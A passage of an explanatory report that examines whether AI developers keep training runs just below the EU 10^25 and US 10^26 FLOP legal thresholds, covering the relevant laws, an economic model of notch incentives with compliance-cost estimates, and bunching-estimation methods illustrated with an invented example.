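# Testing whether AI developers keep training runs below the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds

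## Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have based legal duties on it. In the European Union, a developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must carry out risk assessments and file incident reports, which developers of smaller models don't have to do. California, New York and Illinois have set a similar threshold at 10^26. A fixed threshold gives developers some reason to stay just below it. Do developers hold training runs below these thresholds, and could anyone outside the company tell if they did?

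Economists test whether people stay below a threshold by looking for bunching, meaning more cases just below it than a smooth distribution would have. Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of AI training compute yet. Before counting models, a researcher needs to know what the laws measure, where each threshold lies and when developers learned of it.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP is a total amount of computation, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains the difference with a car, where training compute corresponds to the distance travelled.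 The two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands FLOPs as operations "per second", although every compute threshold in it is a total.

Training more slowly therefore does not keep a developer below a threshold. A computing cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second reaches 10^25 operations in about 116 days. A cluster ten times as fast takes under 12 days, but both runs count as the same amount of compute under the law.

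The 10^26 threshold is ten times the European threshold of 10^25, though the exponents differ by only one. A developer could train ten models at the European threshold before using a total of 10^26 operations. Because training compute varies by multiples from one model to another, analysts usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold increase the same width. On that scale, the midpoint between the two thresholds is about 3.2 × 10^25.

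For language models there is a rule of thumb that needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

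Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one. By the same formula, Meta would have had to stop training a model of this size after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it used, to stay under 10^25 FLOP. It would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10^26. A developer could also stay under a threshold by training a smaller model on the same amount of data, or by reducing both.

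Legislators chose compute because it rises with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle check it afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives these reasons. Compute also rises with spending, so a compute threshold covers the best-funded developers and spares small companies and universities.

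### The thresholds and their dates

The EU has the AI Act, and three US states now have laws on the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms. The table also includes two earlier US measures that no longer bind anyone, because a developer planning a run in 2024 would have had them in mind.

| Measure | Line (FLOP) | Proposed or announced | Signed or in force | Duties apply |
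|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 30 October 2023 | 30 October 2023 | January 2024 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | December 2023 (political agreement) | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a cost test | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
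| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Passed June 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | By June 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

In December 2026, then, two lines actually bind: 10^25 in Europe, for the past sixteen months, and 10^26 in California, for the past eleven. (CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53. That is when the state's own annual reports on incidents begin; the developers' duties started a year earlier.)

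The date a threshold is announced matters as much as the date it applies, because developers can respond only to a threshold they know about or expect. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a list of models above 10^25 FLOP by the research group Epoch AI, which starts with GPT-4, from March 2023. The EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act nine months later, so the size of GPT-4 is very unlikely to be a reaction to it. Developers may also adapt well before a duty applies, because a model they plan today will still be on the market when it does.

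### What crossing a line triggers

Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. According to Rijo, the notification is due within two weeks of crossing the threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. CSIS lists deadlines for reporting incidents that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to a person's health or to property.

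The 10^25 FLOP threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up with a model above it has the same duties as Google. The extra duties apply to each model separately, so a company with one model above the threshold and five below it has them for only one model.

Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties from about 10^23 FLOP, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is still regulated. Its developer will probably avoid the extra duties that apply from 10^25, but this is not guaranteed, because the European AI Office, which supervises these models, can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, and the full set of duties then applies.

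The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold does not seem to have changed. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but Rijo still gives the same figure in an account from October of that year. Erben and colleagues point out that Article 51(3) provides for updates as the technology develops.

The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies, regardless of revenue, to report training runs above that size and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. According to CSIS, the threshold is still the reference point for most of the state bills.

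California's legislature tried to build on it with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the 10^26 line and drops the cost test. The statute, of which there is a copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model above the line, or has begun to train one and intends to go past it. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Their duties differ:

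- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with information such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. It must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency reports and send the state a regular summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

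SB 53 applies the first group of duties even to developers with no revenue, so CSIS understates its reach by describing it as covering only developers with revenue above $500 million.

In California, a model's training compute triggers the status of frontier developer, but the status applies to the company, so the first crossing probably brings the largest compliance burden. A company that has never trained a frontier model has to set up incident reporting and, if it is large, write a framework. A company that already has both must mainly publish another transparency report for its next model. If the Californian threshold causes any avoidance, it would probably appear among companies that have never crossed it. Because the law also covers intended compute, a company that plans a run of more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer when training begins. A company that wants to avoid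 that status therefore has good reason to settle the size of the run beforehand.

New York's amended RAISE Act sets nearly the same rule as California's law. It uses the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test, according to Rijo. An earlier version had the $100 million cost test from SB 1047 and a second tier, with a $5 million cost test, for distilled models, which are small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. Legislators dropped both. Developers covered by the Act must publish a safety framework, as in California, but CSIS gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

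The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, including the 10^26 FLOP threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As in California, the legal status applies to the developer, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that most of the obligations fall on developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Illinois also requires those companies to undergo a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party. Neither the California nor the New York law has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which gives the Illinois penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The audit may well raise the cost of crossing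 the threshold more than anything else in the three state laws, but it does not start until 2028.

A revenue test weakens the incentive to stay below a compute threshold for only some developers. A company with billions in revenue takes on all the duties at once when it passes 10^26 FLOP. A young company with a large training budget and few customers takes on only the lighter duties, so it has less to gain by stopping short. The laws also differ in which parts of the training process they count towards the total, which matters for a developer close to a threshold.

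### Pending bills

No federal statute sets a general compute threshold for AI models at present, and the main bills in Congress would leave the line at 10^26. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Obernolte's office explained in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers above the line into tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months:

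| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published risk framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

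The spending test would catch companies that the state revenue tests miss. A start-up that takes in $100 million over three years and spends $1 billion on development is not a large frontier developer in California, but it would be under this bill. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Developers would thus face the same compute threshold with different legal consequences. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

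The bill is not close to passing. As of early September, its entry on the legislative tracker LegiScan, *US HB9925* (2026), showed a referral to two House committees in July and no later action. On 17 September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

A Senate bill would place a much heavier burden on developers that cross the 10^26 threshold. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes federal bills, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, though Congress could later approve a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a Biometric Update article,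 reports that developers above the threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. None of the state laws delays a release in this way, and a company racing its competitors might use less training compute to avoid the wait.

Massachusetts is considering a bill with the same compute and revenue tests as New York's. A Michigan bill sets its thresholds by spending. According to CSIS, it would apply to developers that spend more than $5 million on compute for a model and more than $100 million on all their models within twelve months. A developer that wanted to avoid that law would limit its spending and would have no particular reason to keep its training runs just below 10^26 FLOP.

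The existing thresholds may also change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider, among other factors, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model meets the definition. A draft bill by the AI company Anthropic would set a lower American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to a post by the investor David Sacks covered in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic has since said that it will revise the draft, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

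## What avoidance would look like in theory

A developer planning a training run weighs what extra compute adds to the model against what it costs. Up to 10^25 FLOP, each further operation costs only chip time and electricity. The operation that crosses the threshold also brings a set of legal duties, and later operations add little to them. Economists call such a threshold a notch, as distinct from a kink, where only the cost of each further unit changes. A tax rate that rises from 20% to 30% above a certain income creates a kink, because the tax on the first dollar over the cutoff is ten cents more than on the dollar before it. A flat fee of $1,000 for everyone above the cutoff creates a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, describes a kink as a change in the slope of the set of options and a notch as a change in its level.

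People respond much more strongly to notches than to kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied income tax records from Pakistan, where the tax rate on a person's whole income jumped at each bracket. They found clusters of taxpayers just below the notches and gaps just above them. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead of notches. The clusters and gaps disappeared, and almost no clusters formed at the kinks.

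### When it pays to stop short

Let C be the compute of a training run and p the price of one FLOP. Suppose the finished model is worth a ln C to the developer, where a is a sum of money. Each doubling of compute then adds the same value, about 0.69a, which is a simple way to express diminishing returns. The developer's profit is

a ln C − pC

and it is highest where the value of one more operation, a/C, equals its price p. The preferred run is therefore C* = a/p. It costs pC* = a, so a is also the developer's training bill when no law gets in the way.

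Now add a threshold T and a fixed compliance cost F, which the developer pays only if C is greater than T. A developer whose preferred run is below T carries on as before. For the others, let r be the preferred run divided by the threshold. Profit rises all the way up to C*, so a developer that stays below should go right up to T, and one that crosses should train at C*. The two options are worth:

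- Cross and train at C*: a ln C* − a − F
- Stop at T: a ln T − a/r

Stopping is the better choice when

ln r − 1 + 1/r < F/a

The left side is the profit a developer loses by shrinking the run, as a share of its training bill. The loss is only about 0.1% of the bill for a preferred run 5% above the threshold, but 19% for one at twice the threshold. Close to the preferred size, the last operations are worth barely more than they cost, so a developer loses little by cutting them and still saves all of F. Even a small compliance cost should therefore keep some runs below the threshold.

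If compliance costs $1 million and the training bill is $100 million, F/a is 0.01 and the two sides are equal at r ≈ 1.156 (0.145 − 1 + 0.865 = 0.010). The developer stops at the threshold if its preferred run is up to about 16% above it. With a training bill of $10 million, F/a is 0.1 and the limit rises to r ≈ 1.62 (0.482 − 1 + 0.617 ≈ 0.10), so a developer might cut its run by as much as 38%.

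A run at 10^25 FLOP costs about a tenth as much as one at 10^26, so the same compliance cost should change behaviour more at the European threshold than at the American one. The effect is far from proportional to the compliance cost, though. When the compliance cost F is small compared with the cost of the run, the range of runs that shrink extends about √(2F/a) above the threshold, so cutting F to a quarter would only halve that range.

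### Published estimates of the compliance cost

The $1 million is close to a published estimate. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by an AI policy non-profit, estimated that compliance would cost roughly €0.98 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP. This covers five extra staff for four months of internal evaluations (about €483,000), an external evaluation (€138,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The same items come to €1.41 million at 10^26 FLOP. Compliance costs thus rise by less than half while compute rises tenfold, which makes the threshold very close to what Kleven and Waseem call a pure notch, a jump in cost with no change in slope.

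Applying these figures takes one more step. If developers all pay about the same price for compute, a developer whose preferred run is r times the threshold has a bill of r times b, where b is the cost of a run exactly at the threshold. The condition for stopping becomes

r ln r − r + 1 < F/b

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated b at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price for chips and counted only the final large run, excluding staff costs. The table uses their figures and treats one euro as equal to one dollar. Its last two rows show a much higher compliance cost.

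| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compliance cost | Runs that shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $7 million | $0.98 million | Up to 1.57 times the threshold |
| 10^26 | $70 million | $1.41 million | Up to 1.21 times |
| 10^25 | $7 million | $10 million | Up to 3.12 times |
| 10^26 | $70 million | $10 million | Up to 1.58 times |

Cheaper compute gives companies more reason to stay below a fixed threshold. If the cost of a run halved and the compliance cost stayed the same, the limits in the first two rows would rise to about 1.84 and 1.30. Buying chips for a run costs much more than renting them. The Future Society estimates hardware and energy costs at about €193 million for 10^25 FLOP and €1.95 billion for 10^26, which would lower the limits to 1.10 and 1.04. Rental prices are probably the better guide, because a company can reuse the chips it buys.

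The compliance figures are weak evidence of what the present law costs. The memo estimated the cost of complying with a draft article from the European Parliament, which it treated as the most demanding version under discussion, and it argued for stricter rules because the costs were "negligible". The final rules may cost more, since the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes "far beyond current industry practices", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The memo also counts salaries and fees but not the cost of delay. For a model that would earn $100 million a year, a two-week wait for an evaluation would cost nearly $4 million in revenue, four times the memo's total estimate.

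The estimates for the American threshold are lower and rougher. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under President Biden's executive order. It expected them to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, and thought there were between zero and 15 such companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 each. Industry groups called the official estimate far too low. The only dollar figure Rinehart cites, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who had no obvious knowledge of these costs.

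Another article for AEI estimates that compliance with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, but language models produced those numbers after reading the law. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in Rinehart's article, 2,810 hours would cost about $280,000. By the formula above, developers would avoid that cost by shrinking a run only if it would otherwise exceed 10^26 FLOP by no more than about 9%.

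### What the counts should show

If developers behaved exactly as in the model, every run that would have landed a little above a threshold would stop right at it. A chart of training runs would show extra runs at the threshold and an equal number missing above it. With the published cost estimates, the gap would extend to 1.57 × 10^25 FLOP for the lower threshold and 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP for the higher one. Developers would not shrink larger runs, because the compliance cost does not depend on how far a run exceeds the threshold.

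These ranges are narrow on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that, without the law, there would be 20 runs in each factor of ten of compute, spread evenly on that scale. About four would fall in the affected range above 10^25 and one or two in the range above 10^26, so even full avoidance would move only a handful of models below the thresholds.

In practice, the excess would probably spread out somewhat below the threshold, because a careful developer leaves a margin in case a regulator counts its operations differently. Some developers may not respond at all. In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners with incomes just above a notch stayed there, even though earning slightly less would have let them work less and keep more money. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to frictions such as inattention and the difficulty of adjusting one's income. The theory paper *Partial Identification from Bunching at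 Kinks and Notches* (2022) likewise treats a spread-out cluster with no gap above it as a sign of frictions, and describes this pattern as typical.

AI developers should find it easier to stay below a threshold than wage earners do. They plan large runs in detail and can calculate the compute beforehand. According to the law firm Steptoe, European rules require a provider to estimate a large run's compute before it starts and to notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. A company that wants to stay below the threshold therefore has the information and time to do so.

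Neither the excess nor the gap should appear before developers expect the rule. In Europe, they could have known little about the threshold until the political agreement of December 2023. The Future Society's memo shows that proposals at the time ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. A cluster below 10^25 among models from 2022 would therefore need some other explanation. Bunching should also fade when a rule ends, as it did in Pakistan. The end of Biden's executive order in January 2025 is a poor test, because that June New York's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold.

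### How the laws change the incentive

Under the three state laws, a company's first crossing adds the largest burden, because the company keeps the legal status afterward. The model instead treats every crossing alike. A company that has already crossed avoids little more than the work of another transparency report by keeping its next AI model small. Even that report may take little extra work. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois law lets developers put the required information in the system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release.

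For a newcomer, by contrast, lasting duties raise the cost of crossing the threshold for the first time. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required a company to keep filing for seven quarters after its last large run, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. A newcomer should count the cost of these later filings as part of F. But if it expects to cross the threshold next year anyway, staying below it now only postpones that cost.

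The revenue tests in the state laws lower F for well-funded start-ups with few sales. This probably affects only a few developers, since hardly any company can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars building frontier systems.

In Europe, the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can seek to avoid the extra duties by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes. The duties remain if the Commission rejects the argument. The European Commission (2025) can also impose them on a model below the threshold by designating it on other criteria. Both rules reduce what a developer gains by staying below the threshold. For illustration, with a 20% chance of a successful argument above the threshold and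 a 10% chance of designation below it, the expected saving falls from F to 0.7F, plus the avoided cost of making the argument. A saving of 0.7F would lower the limit at 10^25 from 1.57 to about 1.47, so most of the incentive would remain.

The relevant cost also includes only work the developer would not have done otherwise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds commitments to test for dangerous capabilities and to protect model weights from theft. A company that keeps such commitments has already paid for part of its compliance. CSIS describes the state bills that became law as modest ones that "mirror industrial practice", which suggests a small F at 10^26. The European code is more demanding and applies at 10^25, where runs are cheaper. Both differences suggest stronger avoidance at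 10^25.

Reputation might instead give developers a reason to exceed a threshold. A company may want customers, investors and recruits to see its model as one of the most advanced, and crossing a legal threshold for such models is one way to show this. If this benefit exceeded the compliance cost, some developers would enlarge their runs to cross the threshold, and the excess mass would appear just above it. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit, and developers can also advertise a model's abilities through its test results.

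### The case for and against expecting avoidance

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, listed "gamification" among the likely consequences of compute thresholds. Developers might limit training compute where they could and improve the model with other techniques. They might also keep the share of biological data low, to avoid the stricter threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden's executive order set for biological models.

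The primer draws on Sara Hooker's essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), so the two are not independent predictions. Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued more generally that vague rules for counting FLOP leave loopholes that are easy to exploit. She cited Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neither text reports a case of a developer shrinking a run.

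Hooker also observed that smaller models often beat much larger ones, which suggests that a developer might lose little by shrinking a run. Aya 23 8B, for instance, outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters, and Hooker credits better data and training methods for much of the recent progress. If a developer can replace compute with such improvements at little expense, it loses less by stopping at the threshold than the formula implies, and it would shrink larger runs too.

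Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker, arguing that a developer using a given architecture and training algorithm cannot cut compute without making the model less capable. They regard efficiency gains as ordinary progress that would have happened without the law. They have the better argument on this point, because Hooker compares models from different developers with different methods, and a company that knows how to use data more efficiently would want to do so in its large runs as well. Such improvements would help avoidance only if the threshold led the company to look for them.

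Heim and Koessler come close to saying that large developers would refuse to shrink a run to escape modest duties, though no source says so outright. The Future Society's memo supports this view, putting the cost of compliance at 0.42% of the total investment in a model at 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26. Because compliance costs so little, developers with much larger plans will ignore the threshold. A developer whose preferred run is just over the threshold might still avoid it, however, since stopping just below would mean giving up even less.

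Growth in training compute further shrinks the affected group. Heim and Koessler report that the compute of notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010. A company whose preferred run grew at that rate would go from 1 to 1.57 times the European threshold in about four months, and from 1 to 1.21 times the American one in about seven weeks. Many companies would release no model in that time. Avoidance is more likely among developers whose budgets grow slowly and who expect to stay near 10^25 FLOP for years. Developers may also respond in ways that leave recorded compute unchanged, so a lack of bunching would not prove that developers aren't avoiding the thresholds.

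## How economists measure bunching

Researchers see only the training runs that developers carried out, so they have to estimate the counterfactual distribution, which is the distribution of training compute that would exist without the legal threshold. The excess mass is how many more runs fall just below the threshold than this distribution predicts, and the missing mass is the shortfall above the threshold. The methods for estimating both come from studies of income tax, where governments hold millions of records and the law fixes every cutoff exactly.

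### From kinks to notches

The earliest of these methods dealt with kinks. In standard economic models, as Saez (1999) noted in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, the amount of bunching at a kink is proportional to the elasticity of income. This is the percentage by which people raise their income when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. For a small kink the relationship is roughly

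B ≈ h × K × e × ln[(1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)]

Here B is the excess mass, K the income at the kink, e the elasticity, t₀ and t₁ the tax rates below and above the kink, and h the number of taxpayers per dollar of income near it. Everything after h gives the width, in dollars, of a band of incomes just above K. People who would otherwise have earned an income in that band earn K instead, so a larger cluster implies a stronger response. In the published version (2010), Saez examined the brackets of the American income tax and found bunching only at the income where people start to owe tax.

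Bunched incomes are usually spread around a cutoff, because few people can control their income to the dollar. In *Adjustment Costs and Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) measured bunching among Danish wage earners at the top tax cutoff, which was 267,600 kroner in 2000. Above it, workers kept about 30% less of each extra krone. The economists sorted 6.8 million observations within 50,000 kroner of the cutoff into 1,000-kroner bins. They fitted a smooth curve to the bin counts, leaving out the bins within 7,500 kroner of the cutoff, and extended the curve across the gap. The total number of taxpayers in the gap exceeded the curve's prediction by 81% of the number it predicted for an average bin there.

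The spike is easy to see on a chart, but the response behind it is tiny. By the formula above, the elasticity is 810 / (267,600 × 0.357), or slightly under 0.01. At a lower cutoff, where workers kept only about 10% less of each extra krone, the same elasticity would have produced an excess equal to 16% of the curve's height, but the observed excess was 6%. Chetty and colleagues attribute the gap to adjustment costs, because changing jobs or hours takes effort that a small tax saving doesn't justify. Developers might likewise not bunch below a threshold if its duties cost little to meet, even if they would respond to more expensive ones.

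Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, extended the method to tax notches in Pakistan. At a notch, researchers can measure missing mass as well as excess mass, and part of the missing mass helps them measure frictions such as inattention. A self-employed Pakistani who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed another 12,500 rupees in tax, so someone earning 510,000 took home less than someone earning 500,000. Kleven and Waseem call such incomes dominated, and only frictions can keep anyone there. The full argument also appears as a chapter of Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*.

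Economists estimate these frictions from the share of taxpayers who remain in the dominated region. If that share is a, dividing the excess mass by 1 − a gives the bunching that would occur if everyone could respond. Among the self-employed, 50% to 80% of those in dominated regions remained there, so the correction multiplies the observed bunching by two to five.

This correction is hard to apply to training compute. The tax schedule alone determines which incomes are dominated, but whether a run slightly over a compute threshold is dominated also depends on how much the developer values the slightly better model it gets, which outsiders don't know. A run 5% above 10^25 FLOP could be a mistake for one company and a sensible choice for another, so outsiders can't tell from the runs that remain just above the threshold how many developers overlooked it.

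### The procedure

For a notch, the usual calculation goes as follows.

1. Sort the cases into bins of equal width, with the threshold on the boundary between two bins. For training compute, the bins should be equally wide on a logarithmic scale.
2. Choose a window to leave out, covering the range in which the threshold may have changed the counts. Researchers usually set its lower end by eye, where the counts start to rise above their trend, and begin with an upper end just above the threshold.
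3. Fit a smooth curve to the bins outside the window and extend it across the window. This curve is the estimated counterfactual distribution. Tax researchers typically use a polynomial of the fifth or seventh degree.
4. Add up the differences between the counts and the curve. Inside the window, the surplus below the threshold is the excess mass, and the shortfall above it is the missing mass.
5. Compare the two. If the missing mass is smaller, move the upper end of the window up a little and repeat steps 3 and 4 until they match.
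6. Estimate the error with a bootstrap. Draw at random from the leftover differences between the counts and the curve, add them to the fitted values to make a new set of counts, and repeat the calculation. After many rounds, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

Step 5 relies on the fact that every case that moved below the threshold must have come from above it. But some cases could disappear instead of moving. If a developer cancelled a run or kept its model out of Europe, the missing mass would grow and the excess mass would stay the same. Waseem's thesis argues that this hardly matters close to a notch, because a person whose preferred income is barely above the threshold loses almost nothing by stopping at it and so has little reason to drop out.

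Estimates of bunching need a separate correction for round numbers. Many self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in round thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem measured the clusters at equally round incomes that had no notch, and counted only the bunching beyond that. The compute thresholds are also round numbers, so tests for bunching below them need the same kind of correction.

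### A worked example

Suppose a researcher had exact compute figures for 410 training runs between 10^24.5 and 10^25.5 FLOP, far more than anyone has. The table sorts these invented runs into ten bins, each with an upper limit 1.26 times its lower limit.

| Compute (power of ten) | Runs counted | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 to 24.6 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 24.6 to 24.7 | 46 | 48 | −2 |
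| 24.7 to 24.8 | 47 | 46 | +1 |
| 24.8 to 24.9 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 24.9 to 25.0 | 66 | 42 | +24 |
| 25.0 to 25.1 | 24 | 40 | −16 |
| 25.1 to 25.2 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| 25.2 to 25.3 | 35 | 36 | −1 |
| 25.3 to 25.4 | 36 | 34 | +2 |
| 25.4 to 25.5 | 31 | 32 | −1 |

With so few bins, a straight line is a reasonable curve to fit. The researcher starts with a window of two bins, one on each side of the threshold. The low count of 30 in the bin from 25.1 to 25.2 then pulls the line down, and the calculation gives about 25 extra runs below the threshold but only about 15 missing above it, which leaves about ten extra runs unaccounted for. Widening the window by one bin produces the line in the table, with 24 extra runs below the threshold and 24 missing above it.

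The line averages 40 runs per bin inside the window, so the excess equals 0.6 of a bin. The excess would be this size if every developer whose preferred run was up to 15% above the threshold stayed below it and no one else changed their run. In the example, though, 24 runs remain in the bin just above the threshold and the shortfall extends into the next bin, because some developers near the threshold did not respond and others made larger cuts.

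A bootstrap on these numbers gives a standard error of about 1.4 runs, which is much too small because it reflects only how badly the line fits the bins outside the window. Chetty and colleagues had records for the whole Danish population, so they interpreted their standard error as a measure of errors in the shape of the curve, not of chance. With a few hundred training runs, chance matters. If developers chose the sizes of their runs independently, the count in a bin with 42 expected runs would typically vary by about 6.5 (the square root of 42). The excess of 24 runs is still 3.7 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

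With a tenth as many runs, the same pattern would be weak evidence of bunching. The bin below the threshold would contain about seven runs instead of the expected 4.2, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 13% of the time.

### Tests for a jump at the threshold

A researcher who only wants to know whether the number of cases changes abruptly at a threshold can use a density test, which requires no curve across a window. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, devised one to check whether people alter their scores or incomes to qualify for a programme. The researcher makes a histogram with very narrow bins, none of which includes cases from both sides of the cutoff. A weighted regression then smooths the histogram separately on each side, giving the nearest bins the most weight. The result is an estimate of the density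 just below the cutoff, f₋, and just above it, f₊. The size of the jump is

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

A θ of zero means no jump. In the worked example, the two raw bins next to the threshold give a θ of ln(24/66), or about −1.0, which is a fall of 64%.

McCrary applied the test to two kinds of US vote. In popular elections to the House of Representatives, where no one can control the exact total, the density of vote shares showed no jump at the share needed to win. In roll-call votes inside the House, where members know each other's positions and can bargain before a bill reaches the floor, the density did jump at the share needed to pass. Developers have at least as much control over the size of a training run as House members have over a roll-call vote.

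McCrary's formula for the standard error also shows how many cases the test needs. For n cases and a smoothing range of width h on each side, the standard error of θ is

√[(24/5) × (1/nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

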